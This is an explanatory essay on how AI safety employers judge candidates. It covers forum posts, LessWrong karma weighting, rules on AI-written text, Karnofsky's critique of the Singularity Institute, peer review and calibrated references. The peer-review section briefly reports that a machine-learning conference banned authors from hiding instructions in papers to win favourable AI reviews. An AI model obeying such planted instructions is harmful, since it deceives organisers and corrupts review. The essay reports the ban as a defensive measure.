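A bid for a website job differs from forty posts on decision theory because the bid only promises work, while the posts contain some. A correct proof is also correct whoever typed it. This counts in favour of technical writing, but it helps readers, who want good posts, more than employers, who want to know who will produce the next one. If an AI system did most of the thinking, an employer can subscribe to the same system for much less than a salary.

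### Forums and programs respond

In March 2025 LessWrong barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. Established users could use AI if they added significant value, spent at least a minute on every 50 words, vouched for everything in the result and avoided the usual style of an AI assistant. The last condition amounted to a ban, which the moderators later admitted enforcing "very inconsistently" on existing users.

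By mid-March 2026 LessWrong had stricter rules on AI writing. Authors must put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a block labelled with the model's name. Light editing and research help need no label. Software now scans posts by established users as well as newcomers and rejects any that score too high for unlabelled AI text.

The team's explanation was that people read a post partly to learn what its author thinks. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of some claim, it is no good if the author turns out not to have written the sentence and, on rereading, doesn't believe it. One commenter gave a reason closer to the worked example, calling writing "a proof-of-work that LLM use radically reduces, if not destroys". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Proof of work is a term from computing for evidence that somebody has really spent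 the effort.)

Neel Nanda, who does interpretability research at Google DeepMind (working out what goes on inside AI models), objected that under the rules as written, several of Nanda's most popular posts seemed to need a label that many readers would take as a reason to skip them. Nanda often dictates a full draft, has an AI tidy it up in Nanda's own style, and then edits the result. The moderators answered that those posts were fine and that their detector had found nothing in them. But when Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by every word, a moderator didn't trust people to judge this correctly and said that several high-karma users had got it wrong too.

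Others would rather moderators ignored AI use and judged only quality. In the discussion of *A letter to the editor*, a new member's post about the rejections, one user thought that nobody minds skilful use of AI and that people only want to keep out low-effort posts. Judging only quality could be a sensible rule for a forum, but it doesn't help an employer much, for the reason already given.

The Effective Altruism Forum chose a milder policy. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some people who had hardly used AI disclosed it unnecessarily, while others posted AI-written text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Since July 2026 the forum has run every post through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written where applicable.

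Tremlett and Francis considered leaving the matter to votes but decided against it, because many AI-written posts look worth reading at first but turn out to contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. This is a problem for the argument that reading one more post takes little time. If AI triples the number of unknown writers without adding any able ones, the 50 hours of reading in the earlier example become 150.

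MATS has the strictest rule. According to its *Frequently asked questions* for the winter 2027 program, applicants may not use an LLM to write any part of an application unless a particular form or work test allows it. MATS monitors for AI use and may disqualify people who break the rule.

In the worked example, the weak candidate spends 80 hours on something worth 200. If MATS catches a fraction p of the people who cheat, a cheat's expected gain is 200(1 − p) − 80, which stays positive until p reaches 0.6. MATS would therefore have to catch three cheats in five to remove the incentive, or fewer if being caught also hurt their chances elsewhere. It is hard to say whether detectors are that good. In the 2025 discussion at LessWrong, one participant thought that telling AI text from human text had become much harder within a month or two. In 2026 Tremlett and Francis called Pangram "remarkably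 accurate", but moderators have no easy way to count the posts that both they and the software missed.

A simpler remedy is to ask the author about the post. Someone who worked out an argument can usually say what they tried first and where the argument is weakest. The conversation takes an hour of an expert's time per candidate, so it suits a shortlist better than a thousand applications.

### How karma adds up

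With so much to read, people may be tempted to look at the score instead. On LessWrong, votes from users with more karma count for more, and a user can cast either an ordinary vote or a strong one. *Vote Strength*, by the site's developer jimrandomh, lists the values, last updated in April 2024. Some are below.

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
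| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Each tenfold increase in karma beyond 100 adds three or four points to a strong vote. A post's score is the points from votes for it minus the points from votes against it. A post can get 30 points from thirty newcomers, or from four people if two have 100,000 karma and vote strongly (26 points) and two have 1,000 karma and vote normally (4 points). Each new post starts with a strong vote from its author, so a veteran's post starts ahead of a beginner's.

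The site asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, which includes good work but also much else. As one reply to *Forum karma overrates some posts* explains, karma measures appeal to the whole audience, so a post that only some people can follow will score lower. Suppose 40 people can follow a proof and 30 of them upvote it, while 1,000 people read a post about a quarrel in the community and 150 of them upvote it. If each vote counts for one point, the quarrel post scores 150 and the proof scores 30, even though three quarters of the proof's readers liked it and only 15 per cent of the quarrel post's readers did.

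A writer's score also depends on when readers vote and how much the writer posts. In a comment on LessWrong's *Vote strength*, one user said they save posts and read them months later, when the comments already seem to be in about the right order and there seems little point in voting. The same user votes strongly, both for and against, during community controversies. Michael St Jules, one of the highest scorers on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, attributed that mainly to many comments that each earned one or two upvotes.

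### The complaint about vote power

St Jules was replying to Arepo (2022), who complained in *Revisiting the karma system* about the Effective Altruism Forum, which uses the same software as LessWrong. Arepo had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had a strong vote worth five points and was close to getting six. The most active users tend to be the most committed, and Arepo thought giving them extra votes would make a community that already agreed too much agree even more. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, described the same problem as a loop in which people with popular views get more karma, which gives them more power to reward popular views.

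Arepo also worried about score inflation. As a forum grows, each post has more potential voters, and those voters have had longer to gain voting power, so recent posts score higher than equally good old ones. Arepo admitted that this was hard to separate from the growth of the forum itself. Either way, an employer comparing two candidates has a problem, because a hundred points from a forum's early years may mean more than a hundred points today.

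Stefan Schubert, replying to Arepo, wanted a bigger difference in vote power because the best-informed users' opinions are more informative. Schubert also guessed that people with heavy votes mostly avoid subjects they don't know. LessWrong introduced weighted votes partly to keep a rush of new users from overwhelming the site. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a set of answers to Howard's poll, one user thought weighted votes helped make moderation sustainable. Voters also don't downvote everything they disagree with. When a LessWrong post offered a bet to people who expected advanced AI soon, it got more than three times the karma of anything else published that day.

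Weighted voting may well be good for a forum. For hiring, the most damaging comment came from Guy Raveh. He told Schubert that long activity on a forum might show that someone is well informed about what other posters think, but is a bad proxy for being "well informed about reality". This is a particular concern for an employer who wants a researcher to find mistakes in the community's favourite ideas.

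### Votes from people you trust

Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development built EigenKarma, a prototype that addresses part of the problem, and presented it in early 2023. Each user sees scores based on whom that user has upvoted, whom those people have upvoted, and so on, so nobody has a single public score.

In a simplified version with three people, Ana is hiring. She has cast ten upvotes, eight of them for Ben, so her trust in Ben is 0.8. Ben has given half of his upvotes to Chloe, whom Ana has never read, so Ana's trust in Chloe is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If a thousand strangers upvote Chloe, her ordinary karma goes up by at least a thousand, but Ana still sees 0.4 because neither she nor Ben has ever upvoted any of those strangers. An employer who had never upvoted Ben, or anyone connected to him, would see zero for Chloe.

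This makes it much harder to gain influence through fake accounts or an easily pleased crowd. The designers suggested a grantmaker could start from a few interpretability researchers and ask which applicants those researchers rate highly, directly or through others. They were already testing it with a few organisations, including Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events.

Readers immediately spotted two drawbacks. Someone could open a new account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusted. And a newcomer with no upvotes is invisible to everyone, which is a serious problem for hiring because judging people by their writing should help unknown outsiders most. Ana also learns nothing about Chloe's arguments from the 0.4. The score is closer to automatic vouching, and if Ben has poor taste, Ana's scores will reflect it.

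### Employers who read the posts

There is much better evidence that employers read candidates' posts than that they look up candidates' karma. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* recommends having a personal website, and its author learned after being hired that a post on theirs had been "fairly influential" in the decision. Since posts on a personal website have no karma, somebody must have read it.

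It is hard to find any employer in the field that has used the karma score itself since 2012. The Visiting Fellows' point system, which by one recollection rewarded karma, came earlier and applied to people already in the house. Some employers may have looked at scores privately, and few would announce it.

There is good reason to be wary of hiring people by their karma scores. A LessWrong user once defended the site's voting by arguing that nobody makes a living from karma, and expected discussion to get much worse if anyone did. If a laboratory began interviewing everyone with more than 5,000 points, people who wanted jobs there would soon learn which posts earn points fastest.

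Karma can still affect hiring indirectly, because it helps decide which posts an employer sees. St Jules worried that one user with a heavy vote could push a new post off the front page before others had seen it. Habryka answered that this was rarely an issue on LessWrong, since many of the most active voters use a page that lists everything, where a negative score tends to attract a bit of extra attention. But a busy employer may well look only at the front page. LessWrong's annual review, which picks out the older posts that have held up best, is probably a better place to look for lasting work, though it can't help an employer assess someone who has only recently started writing.

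### What an essay leaves out

Much of AI safety is now experimental, and an essay about experiments is poor evidence that its author can run them. The author chose the subject, took as long as they liked, and could leave out whatever didn't work. A job may involve spending three weeks finding out why a training run keeps failing, on a question somebody else chose.

*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* gives the view of someone who ran several hiring rounds at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its main advice is to do the kind of work you want to be hired for, such as testing models, and put it on the code-sharing site GitHub. This keeps most of what people like about judging by writing, since the work is public and needs no degree, but an employer can also run the code to check the results in the write-up.

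Writing is slightly better evidence of whether someone finishes things. A long, dated series like Soares's textbook reviews shows this better than even an excellent single post can, at least for work that one person can do alone. Salamon's 2009 list of useful traits included "great writing skills" separately from the ability to keep projects going without much supervision and a history of completing large ones. Even at an institute that recruited from a blog, the person reading the applications wanted separate evidence for each trait.

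Posts are close to useless for judging whether someone can manage people. A comment thread may show whether someone is patient with critics, but a critic on a forum can leave the conversation. A manager has to tell a colleague that their project is going badly and still work with them the next day. The people who know whether a candidate can do that are mostly those who have worked for them.

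## The case for requiring achievements that outsiders recognise

Many people who have to judge a researcher can't judge the research. Holden Karnofsky was in this position with the Singularity Institute for several years. He had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and people repeatedly asked it about the institute. In an early verdict, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors (GiveWell, 2010).

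Karnofsky was assessing a charity, but an employer who can't follow an applicant's mathematics has much the same problem and could use much the same solution.

### A test for people who can't judge the work

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellowship, and some of Murray's colleagues. According to Karnofsky's notes, he began by agreeing that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a friendly one would be enormously valuable. His intuition was that the institute's work wouldn't help, but he gave this hardly any weight because he knew so little about AI.

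He therefore looked at how better-informed people responded to the institute. The famous ones mostly ignored its arguments, and the people he knew who were best placed to judge had roughly the same doubts as he did. Impressive people spoke at its annual conference, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

Next he looked for achievements, meaning things that many people have tried to do and few have managed, such as patents, commercially viable inventions and publications. The institute had publications, but they were in philosophy, and he wasn't sure how relevant they were.

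Karnofsky thought that people with rare insight ought to be able to turn some of it into results that others value, even if making AI safe didn't require results such as a patent. A long absence of such results was therefore a reason to doubt the insight. Trying for them would also make the institute answer to "something other than your own intuitions". This second reason holds even if the first is weak. A group that tries to sell a translation program soon finds out whether it works, but it may learn very little about its own ability if it spends that year on a theory of machines nobody has built.

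### What the institute said in 2011

The staff pointed first to their supporters. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the past year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. Karnofsky hadn't known about Tallinn and said that talking to him might change his mind.

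The staff were also trying to publish in academic journals, and they hoped to set up a panel of recognised experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to demonstrate their general competence. They said they had few achievements so far because they had changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, but decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky did not object to changing direction, but said that an outsider still had to wait for the results. The staff thought this was fair.

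The Singularity Institute was less willing to produce patents and products. It wanted someone to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, and publishing general advances might help the wrong people. Karnofsky answered that the institute could stick to harmless areas, such as speech recognition and translation.

The institute's reason for hiding its advances was better than anyone could have known at the time. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper that tested it mainly on translation. But a group with no advances to hide could give the same excuse, and an outsider couldn't tell it from a group that had some.

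In the edited transcript of their conversation that May, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagreed about commercial by-products. Tallinn compared the institute to people looking for a cure for a terminal disease, and thought it odd to insist that the cure also be useful for something else. Karnofsky then admitted that he was struggling to find any way to evaluate the team, since he saw few technical credentials or accomplishments. Tallinn replied that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch for the staff as very intelligent and immersed in the right problems.

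Karnofsky had asked for something he could check, but he got another person's word. Tallinn had said earlier in the same call that he knew only a limited amount about the institute's research, so his recommendation was better evidence that the staff were clever than that their research was good.

### The criticism of May 2012

A year later Karnofsky trusted his own objections more. He had talked at length with the institute's supporters, read most of what they recommended, and found no clear answer to his main points. One was that an advanced AI could be a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but doesn't drive the car. He thought the institute had assumed that a powerful AI would act in the world by itself.

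Karnofsky also re-examined the team's record and looked more closely at its famous supporters. He could find no statement by Thiel or the inventor Ray Kurzweil agreeing with the institute's specific views, and their conference talks suggested that they didn't agree. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. A clear public endorsement from either would have influenced Karnofsky somewhat, but he could infer little about a person's beliefs from a donation or a speech.

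He had enjoyed the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, and disagreed with very little in them. But he didn't think they showed that their author reasoned unusually well, any more than enjoyable essays about basketball would show that their author could play. He would have been more impressed by a successful business, a prestigious award or a clear innovation.

This directly challenges the practice of judging people by their writing, but it counts more against essays that describe how to think than against new proofs. A proof, such as the one Soares helped to find at his first workshop, is an example of the work itself, and any competent mathematician can check it.

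Karnofsky also connected the missing achievements to hiring. He thought the institute was overconfident about its own rationality and so tended to choose staff who shared its preconceptions. If he was right, the problem could perpetuate itself, because those staff would go on to judge the next applicants. An achievement that outsiders recognise is useful here because people outside the group have judged it.

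### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser, by then executive director, had seen a draft of the criticism and accepted much of it, especially about past management. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, published that July, Muehlhauser (2012) also conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and, as far as he knew, hadn't tried very hard to get them. He was prouder that the leading AI textbook had several pages on AI risk and discussed the work of people linked to the institute, but left out machine ethics, an older and much larger academic field.

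He argued that commercial products would mostly be a large distraction from the institute's real work. This is a serious objection to the test. If a researcher has to spend two years on speech recognition to prove that they deserve a job in AI safety, the field loses two years of their work, and may lose the researcher too if speech recognition pays better.

He agreed that the institute should test itself wherever it could, but forecasts about the next 30 years don't give quick feedback. He then mentioned that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did similar forecasting and had plenty of peer-reviewed publications, and that its director, Nick Bostrom, had won major awards. This example rather helps Karnofsky's case, since it shows that a group could work on very odd questions and still win recognition. But Oxford's name must have made that easier, and Bostrom thought an independent group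 had advantages too, such as being able to hire people with "non-standard backgrounds".

Muehlhauser also argued, citing the psychologist Keith Stanovich, that rationality only weakly predicts success in life, and that anyone who wants success more reliably should inherit a billion dollars. Karnofsky answered in the comments that rationality strongly predicted success among people as privileged as most of the institute's supporters. Muehlhauser replied that his evidence came from studies of privileged Westerners, and wondered whether Karnofsky, who cited no studies of his own, measured rationality differently from psychologists. The disagreement matters for hiring because an employer can safely require achievements if able people nearly always have some by the age of 30, but will turn away many able people if luck and money matter more.

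Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, asked which achievements would be enough. Karnofsky had named kinds of achievement without saying how much a group needed to have achieved, but he did say that groups with broader missions should meet a higher standard. A group with one narrow task can promise specific results and let donors check them, whereas a group that proposes to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best is asking donors to trust its general ability. The same distinction makes sense in hiring. Someone who will choose a team's research direction needs a stronger record than someone hired to run a set of experiments, who needs to show that they can run experiments.

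Yudkowsky told one reader that if his writings on AI and decision theory hadn't convinced them that he could pick good mathematical problems, they should give their money to a different charity. The reader replied that even a very good art critic hasn't shown that they can paint. Another reader suggested that the institute test its rationality on an imaginary share portfolio and, if that went well for a few months, risk $1,000.

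### Karnofsky changes his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, and had come to advocate funding work on AI risk. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains the change briefly, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explains it at much greater length.

In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject would have credentialed experts. If they didn't endorse the institute's arguments, he thought, they probably had strong objections that they weren't bothering to state. He guessed that one of those objections was the difference between tools and agents.

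After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in its dangers, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, but didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about those dangers. Karnofsky found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticise it harshly, but it got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the critics' arguments weak, and no AI researcher he came across used the argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections didn't exist.

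He concluded that no academic field contained the relevant experts, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. In future he would be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence that an argument was wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Karnofsky at first thinks an argument is as likely to be sound as not. Let s be the chance that experts stay silent if it is sound, and u the chance that they stay silent if it is unsound. After hearing nothing from them, he should believe that

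P(sound | silence) = s/(s + u).

If the experts have studied the argument, s might be 0.2 and u 0.9, because most of them would speak up for a sound and important idea. Their silence then lowers the chance that the argument is sound from 50 to about 18 per cent. If hardly any of them have looked at it, they will probably be silent whether or not the argument is sound. With s at 0.85 and u still at 0.9, the chance falls only to about 49 per cent. Karnofsky had been reasoning as if he were in the first case but came to believe he was in the second.

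### How much of the test survives

This was mainly a change of mind about an argument. It does less to excuse a team without achievements, because customers will buy a good translation program whether or not AI researchers care about AI risk.

Karnofsky also became less strict about achievements, for other reasons. He now thought that successful people were often too busy to consider unfamiliar questions carefully, or had habits of thought that suited only their own work. A brilliant machine-learning researcher might never have spent a week on the long-term dangers of AI. He had also read more history and found many thinkers, such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had been right about a great deal mostly by reasoning. He still valued quick feedback highly and thought that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, gave it too little weight.

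The case counts against the original test in one respect. In 2016 Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with being among the first to explain in detail the problem of giving AI the right values, an achievement that outsiders hadn't recognised in 2011. Karnofsky advised donors in 2012 to put their money aside rather than give it to the institute, so a donor who followed the test would have missed what he later called a case of "genuine early insight".

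Outside recognition did a lot to change Karnofsky's mind. The institute had been making similar arguments for years without much success, and people took them seriously only after Bostrom, an Oxford professor, had written them up and a standard textbook's author had agreed. Bostrom had stated the arguments better, but they were no truer than before. Karnofsky's circle had also changed, and a sceptic would say he had become less of an outsider. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had close ties to effective altruism, and he counted this as a minor influence.

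Open Philanthropy also continued to want outside recognition for MIRI's technical work. Its 2016 grant was modest, partly because it had trouble judging the quality of the research. When it made a larger grant, the first reason it gave in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher whom the field generally considered outstanding. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reported that the funder had previously found no comparable reviewer who was so excited about MIRI's research.

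One favourable review is weak evidence, and Open Philanthropy said that it would not normally make such a grant on that basis alone. But the reviewer could assess the mathematics without being an expert on AI risk as a whole, and according to Karnofsky there were hardly any such experts. An employer can likewise send an applicant's proof to a logician, or their code to an engineer, and ask only whether it is good.

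### When outsiders judge the wrong thing

Even a good researcher may need to convince people who will never read the research. A donor has to explain a grant to a board, and a government department has to explain whose advice it took. Achievements that outsiders recognise are therefore valuable whether or not the people who have them do better work.

Jeff Kaufman encountered poor legibility in 2017 when he talked to machine-learning researchers about AI risk. Many of them didn't know that anyone was working on it. One had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything connected with him, and said the 2003 page for would-be programmers was "clearly written by a crank". Kaufman admitted in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* that he had at first thought the page was a parody.

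He also noted that the page was much easier to evaluate than Yudkowsky's more recent work. The same researcher disliked a 2007 technical paper by Yudkowsky, but Kaufman didn't know enough to say whether that was fair. When people can't assess the difficult work, they may judge its author by whatever they can understand, even a 14-year-old recruitment page.

This is almost worthless as evidence about MIRI, because it is the reaction of one unnamed person who already disliked Yudkowsky. But it does show that the problem can occur, and a paper in a respected journal would at least have given the researcher something else to bring up.

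### Peer review and its price

AI safety has grown enormously since then, but much of it still takes place outside universities. Celia Ford took up the complaint in late 2025 in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Transformer is an online publication about AI. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which also pays for a good deal of the research that Ford criticises.)

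Peer review, in which specialists check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, exposes work to people who don't know the author and may not share their assumptions. Ford argues that peer review, together with years of academic training, also earns scientists much of the public's trust. AI safety researchers gave up some of this scrutiny and trust when they began publishing on their own forums and taking money from a small circle of funders. Many of them also live, socialise and work together, so an idea can seem well established because everyone around them believes it.

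Ford gives an example from interpretability research, where researchers from natural language processing, an older academic field, complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing their methods. An employer inside the safety community could easily be impressed by an applicant's "new" technique because nobody there has read the older papers, whereas a reviewer from natural language processing would recognise it.

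But peer review takes time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Reviewing is also difficult and unpaid, and some tired academics now hand it to ChatGPT. A major machine-learning conference has condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from an AI system.

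Requiring outside recognition also rewards conformity. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics thought of alignment as "very fringe". Someone who needed their approval for a doctorate or a permanent post had a good reason to study something else, and Karnofsky had encountered the same fear of looking unserious. If the first AI safety organisations had hired only people with strong academic records, they would have been choosing mostly from people who had avoided the subject.

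Defenders of the separate system add that its forums offer quick, detailed criticism that journals seldom provide. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research group FAR.AI, pointed out that machine-learning researchers have usually seen the big papers online before a conference begins. But when Krueger asked people in AI safety why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper. Neither answer would reassure an employer worried about groupthink.

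The complaint about speed is weaker in hiring than in research. A paper that comes out three months late may be useless to someone studying the newest model, but an employer can still use it to judge what its author can do. The delay mostly hurts beginners, who may have finished only one project and can't wait for a decision on it before they apply.

Karnofsky's explanation for the experts' silence has also weakened. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and computer science departments now take it more seriously. Far more outsiders could recognise a good experiment on a language model now than in 2012, so it means more when none of them does. But there may still be hardly any outsiders who can judge an unusual piece of theory.

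Employers should also make allowances for applicants from the big AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A researcher could do excellent work there for three years and leave with nothing outsiders can read.

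## The case for relying on a trusted colleague's word

A researcher who has spent three years at an AI company without publishing anything still has colleagues who know how good they are. An employer who knows and trusts one of those colleagues can ask for their opinion of the researcher. Many people who hire for AI safety think that opinion is better evidence than anything on a CV.

### What employers told MATS

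In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out whom AI safety organisations needed and why they found hiring hard. Teichman concluded that employers relied above all on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. Employers learned far more from either of these than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

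MATS calls a good endorsement a calibrated reference. The referee has seen many comparable people and can distinguish between them in their praise. Ordinary academic letters rarely do this because, in a remark Teichman quotes, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers gave much more weight to an evaluation from an AI safety researcher they knew.

Teichman calls the report a synthesis of interview impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees put references first. Fewer of the interviews dealt with governance, so the finding mostly concerns technical jobs. The employers described what convinces them, but nobody checked whether the people they hired on a colleague's word did better than their other hires.

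MATS also has a stake in whether employers rely on recommendations, since its mentors can recommend its fellows, and Teichman ends by asking for donations. But he also passes on an unwelcome finding, that three-month fellowships are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision.

Employers have also given job seekers rather different advice. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarised a survey in which the leaders of AI safety organisations strongly urged people to publish their work. The two findings are compatible, because a job seeker can publish a project next month but can't arrange to have spent the past year working with a senior researcher. The respondents also recommended going to events and getting to know people.

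### Why a bad hire is expensive

In 2009 the Singularity Institute could take a chance on an unproven fellow because a mistake cost about $3,000 plus lodging. Many AI safety organisations now have money for salaries but too few senior people to supervise newcomers. According to MATS, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, even with funding for more.

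Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, described the same problem in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that once an organisation reaches a certain size, the main question is whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra management. He believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. A manager who spent half of a 40-hour week supervising 18 people would have just over an hour for each.

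Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager has 12 hours a week for six people and gives each of them two. If one of them needs six hours, the other five have to share six hours instead of ten. The bad hire costs a salary and also slows down five people who were doing fine.

Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision. The training organisation BlueDot interviewed more than ten hiring managers for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, and they most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published material from spring 2026, also reported that senior researchers were scarce, but it drew on both of these sets of interviews, so it adds little independent evidence.

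Independence is hard to see in finished work. A paper with five authors doesn't show who noticed that the first experiment was broken and who waited for instructions, but the mentor knows. The mentor may also know whether a fellow has what researchers call taste, the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. As AI systems do more of the coding, it also helps to have watched how a candidate uses them. Teichman found that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that an experienced engineer would correct.

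How much a colleague's word adds depends on the job. In 2024 yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for an earlier MATS report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They thought that people who run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda were fairly easy to spot from CVs and coding tests, but that people who could start a new agenda were much harder to identify. The most widely supported method was for several experts to talk with the candidate at length, usually over some weeks. Few interviewees thought that coding scores or measures of general intelligence could replace those conversations.

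A reference from someone who has already had those conversations saves the next employer from repeating them. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS fellows leave with a reference from a senior researcher, and that it is very hard to get ahead without references from people employers trust.

### Why the referee matters more than the praise

Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them, or 5 per cent, are strong. (These numbers are invented.) A generous referee praises 90 per cent of the strong applicants and 80 per cent of the weak ones, which is 90 strong people and 1,520 weak ones. An applicant with this referee's praise therefore has a 90 in 1,610 chance of being strong, or about 6 per cent, which is barely higher than the 5 per cent chance for applicants as a whole.

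A strict referee praises 60 per cent of the strong applicants and 5 per cent of the weak ones, which makes 60 strong people and 95 weak ones. The chance is now 60 in 155, or about 39 per cent. In general, if a referee praises a fraction a of strong applicants and a fraction b of weak ones,

P(strong | praise) = 0.05a / (0.05a + 0.95b).

The answer depends only on the ratio of a to b, which is 1.125 for the generous referee and 12 for the strict one. The strict referee does not praise 40 of the 100 strong applicants, but their praise is useful because they rarely give it to weak ones.

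Suppose a second strict referee has worked separately with the same 155 people and formed their own opinion. They praise 36 of the 60 strong people and about 5 of the 95 weak ones, so the chance that someone praised by both referees is strong rises to about 88 per cent. If the second referee only repeats what the first told them, they praise all 155 people and the chance stays at 39 per cent.

Even a little copying lowers the chance a lot. If the second referee repeats the first's opinion one time in ten and otherwise judges independently, the chance falls from 88 per cent to about 74. If they repeat it half the time, it falls to 49.

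An employer who requires praise from both strict referees also rejects 64 of the 100 strong applicants. With one vacancy, the employer can accept this, but the 64 need somebody else to notice them, which is harder if they know nobody senior.

Referees for American medical students can be generous. Students who want to train in emergency medicine normally need a standard letter in which emergency doctors compare them with other students. During the pandemic, the specialty also accepted a version from doctors in other fields. Gowman, Dazzo and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Non-Uniform Grade Distribution*, examined 270 of these outside letters at one training program. Doctors put the student in the top 10 per cent in 61.9 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent in an earlier study of the usual letters.

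If the students were typical of their peers, at most 16 per cent of those given the top mark by an outside doctor can have belonged in the top tenth, compared with at most 56 per cent of those given it in the usual letter. The students may have been better than average, and some doctors may have felt sorry for people applying in a pandemic. But Gowman and colleagues also suspected that the outside doctors didn't know how to use the form, and they pointed out that students could ask whichever doctor they expected to rank them highly. Students can't choose who writes the usual letter.

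### Where a colleague's word goes wrong

Candidates for AI safety jobs often choose their own referees, which makes even a strict referee's praise weaker evidence. Suppose a candidate has worked with five strict referees and names one who thinks well of them. A weak candidate has a 5 per cent chance of impressing each one, and so about a 23 per cent chance of impressing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). A strong candidate almost always impresses at least one. Praise from a referee the candidate chose therefore raises the chance that the candidate is strong to only about 19 per cent, half of what it would be if the employer had chosen the referee.

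*What I've learned from informal background checks in EA* (EA is effective altruism) recommends asking trusted contacts about a person instead of relying on the person's hand-picked referees. The contacts should have worked with the person directly, ideally when things weren't going well, so they can describe what went wrong and how the person handled it. This advice is based on one person's experience, including only a couple of cases in which the checks discouraged them, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

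A mentor may also like a fellow after three months on the same project, and the fellow's success reflects well on the mentor. Something similar seems to happen in medicine. *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) reports that students get higher marks at their own institution than on placements elsewhere, and that less experienced letter writers are more generous.

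In a small field, it is easy to mistake one opinion for several. An employer might hear that a candidate is excellent from a former colleague, a grantmaker and a friend, without realising that the other two both heard it from the colleague. Chana, who worked on the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, raised a similar worry in *Correctly calibrated trust* after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Chana thought that people in the movement put too much faith in vague signs of approval, such as a grant or a popular post. Outsiders usually see only that a grant was made, and a funder may pay for a low-risk project despite doubting the person's competence.

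People pass on bad news about someone less readily than good news. Criticising someone can start a long argument, the evidence may be confidential or only a bad feeling, and people with doubts may keep quiet because they think everyone else is impressed. An employer who has heard nothing bad about a candidate is in much the same position as Karnofsky was with the silent AI experts, and should ask whether anyone would have spoken up.

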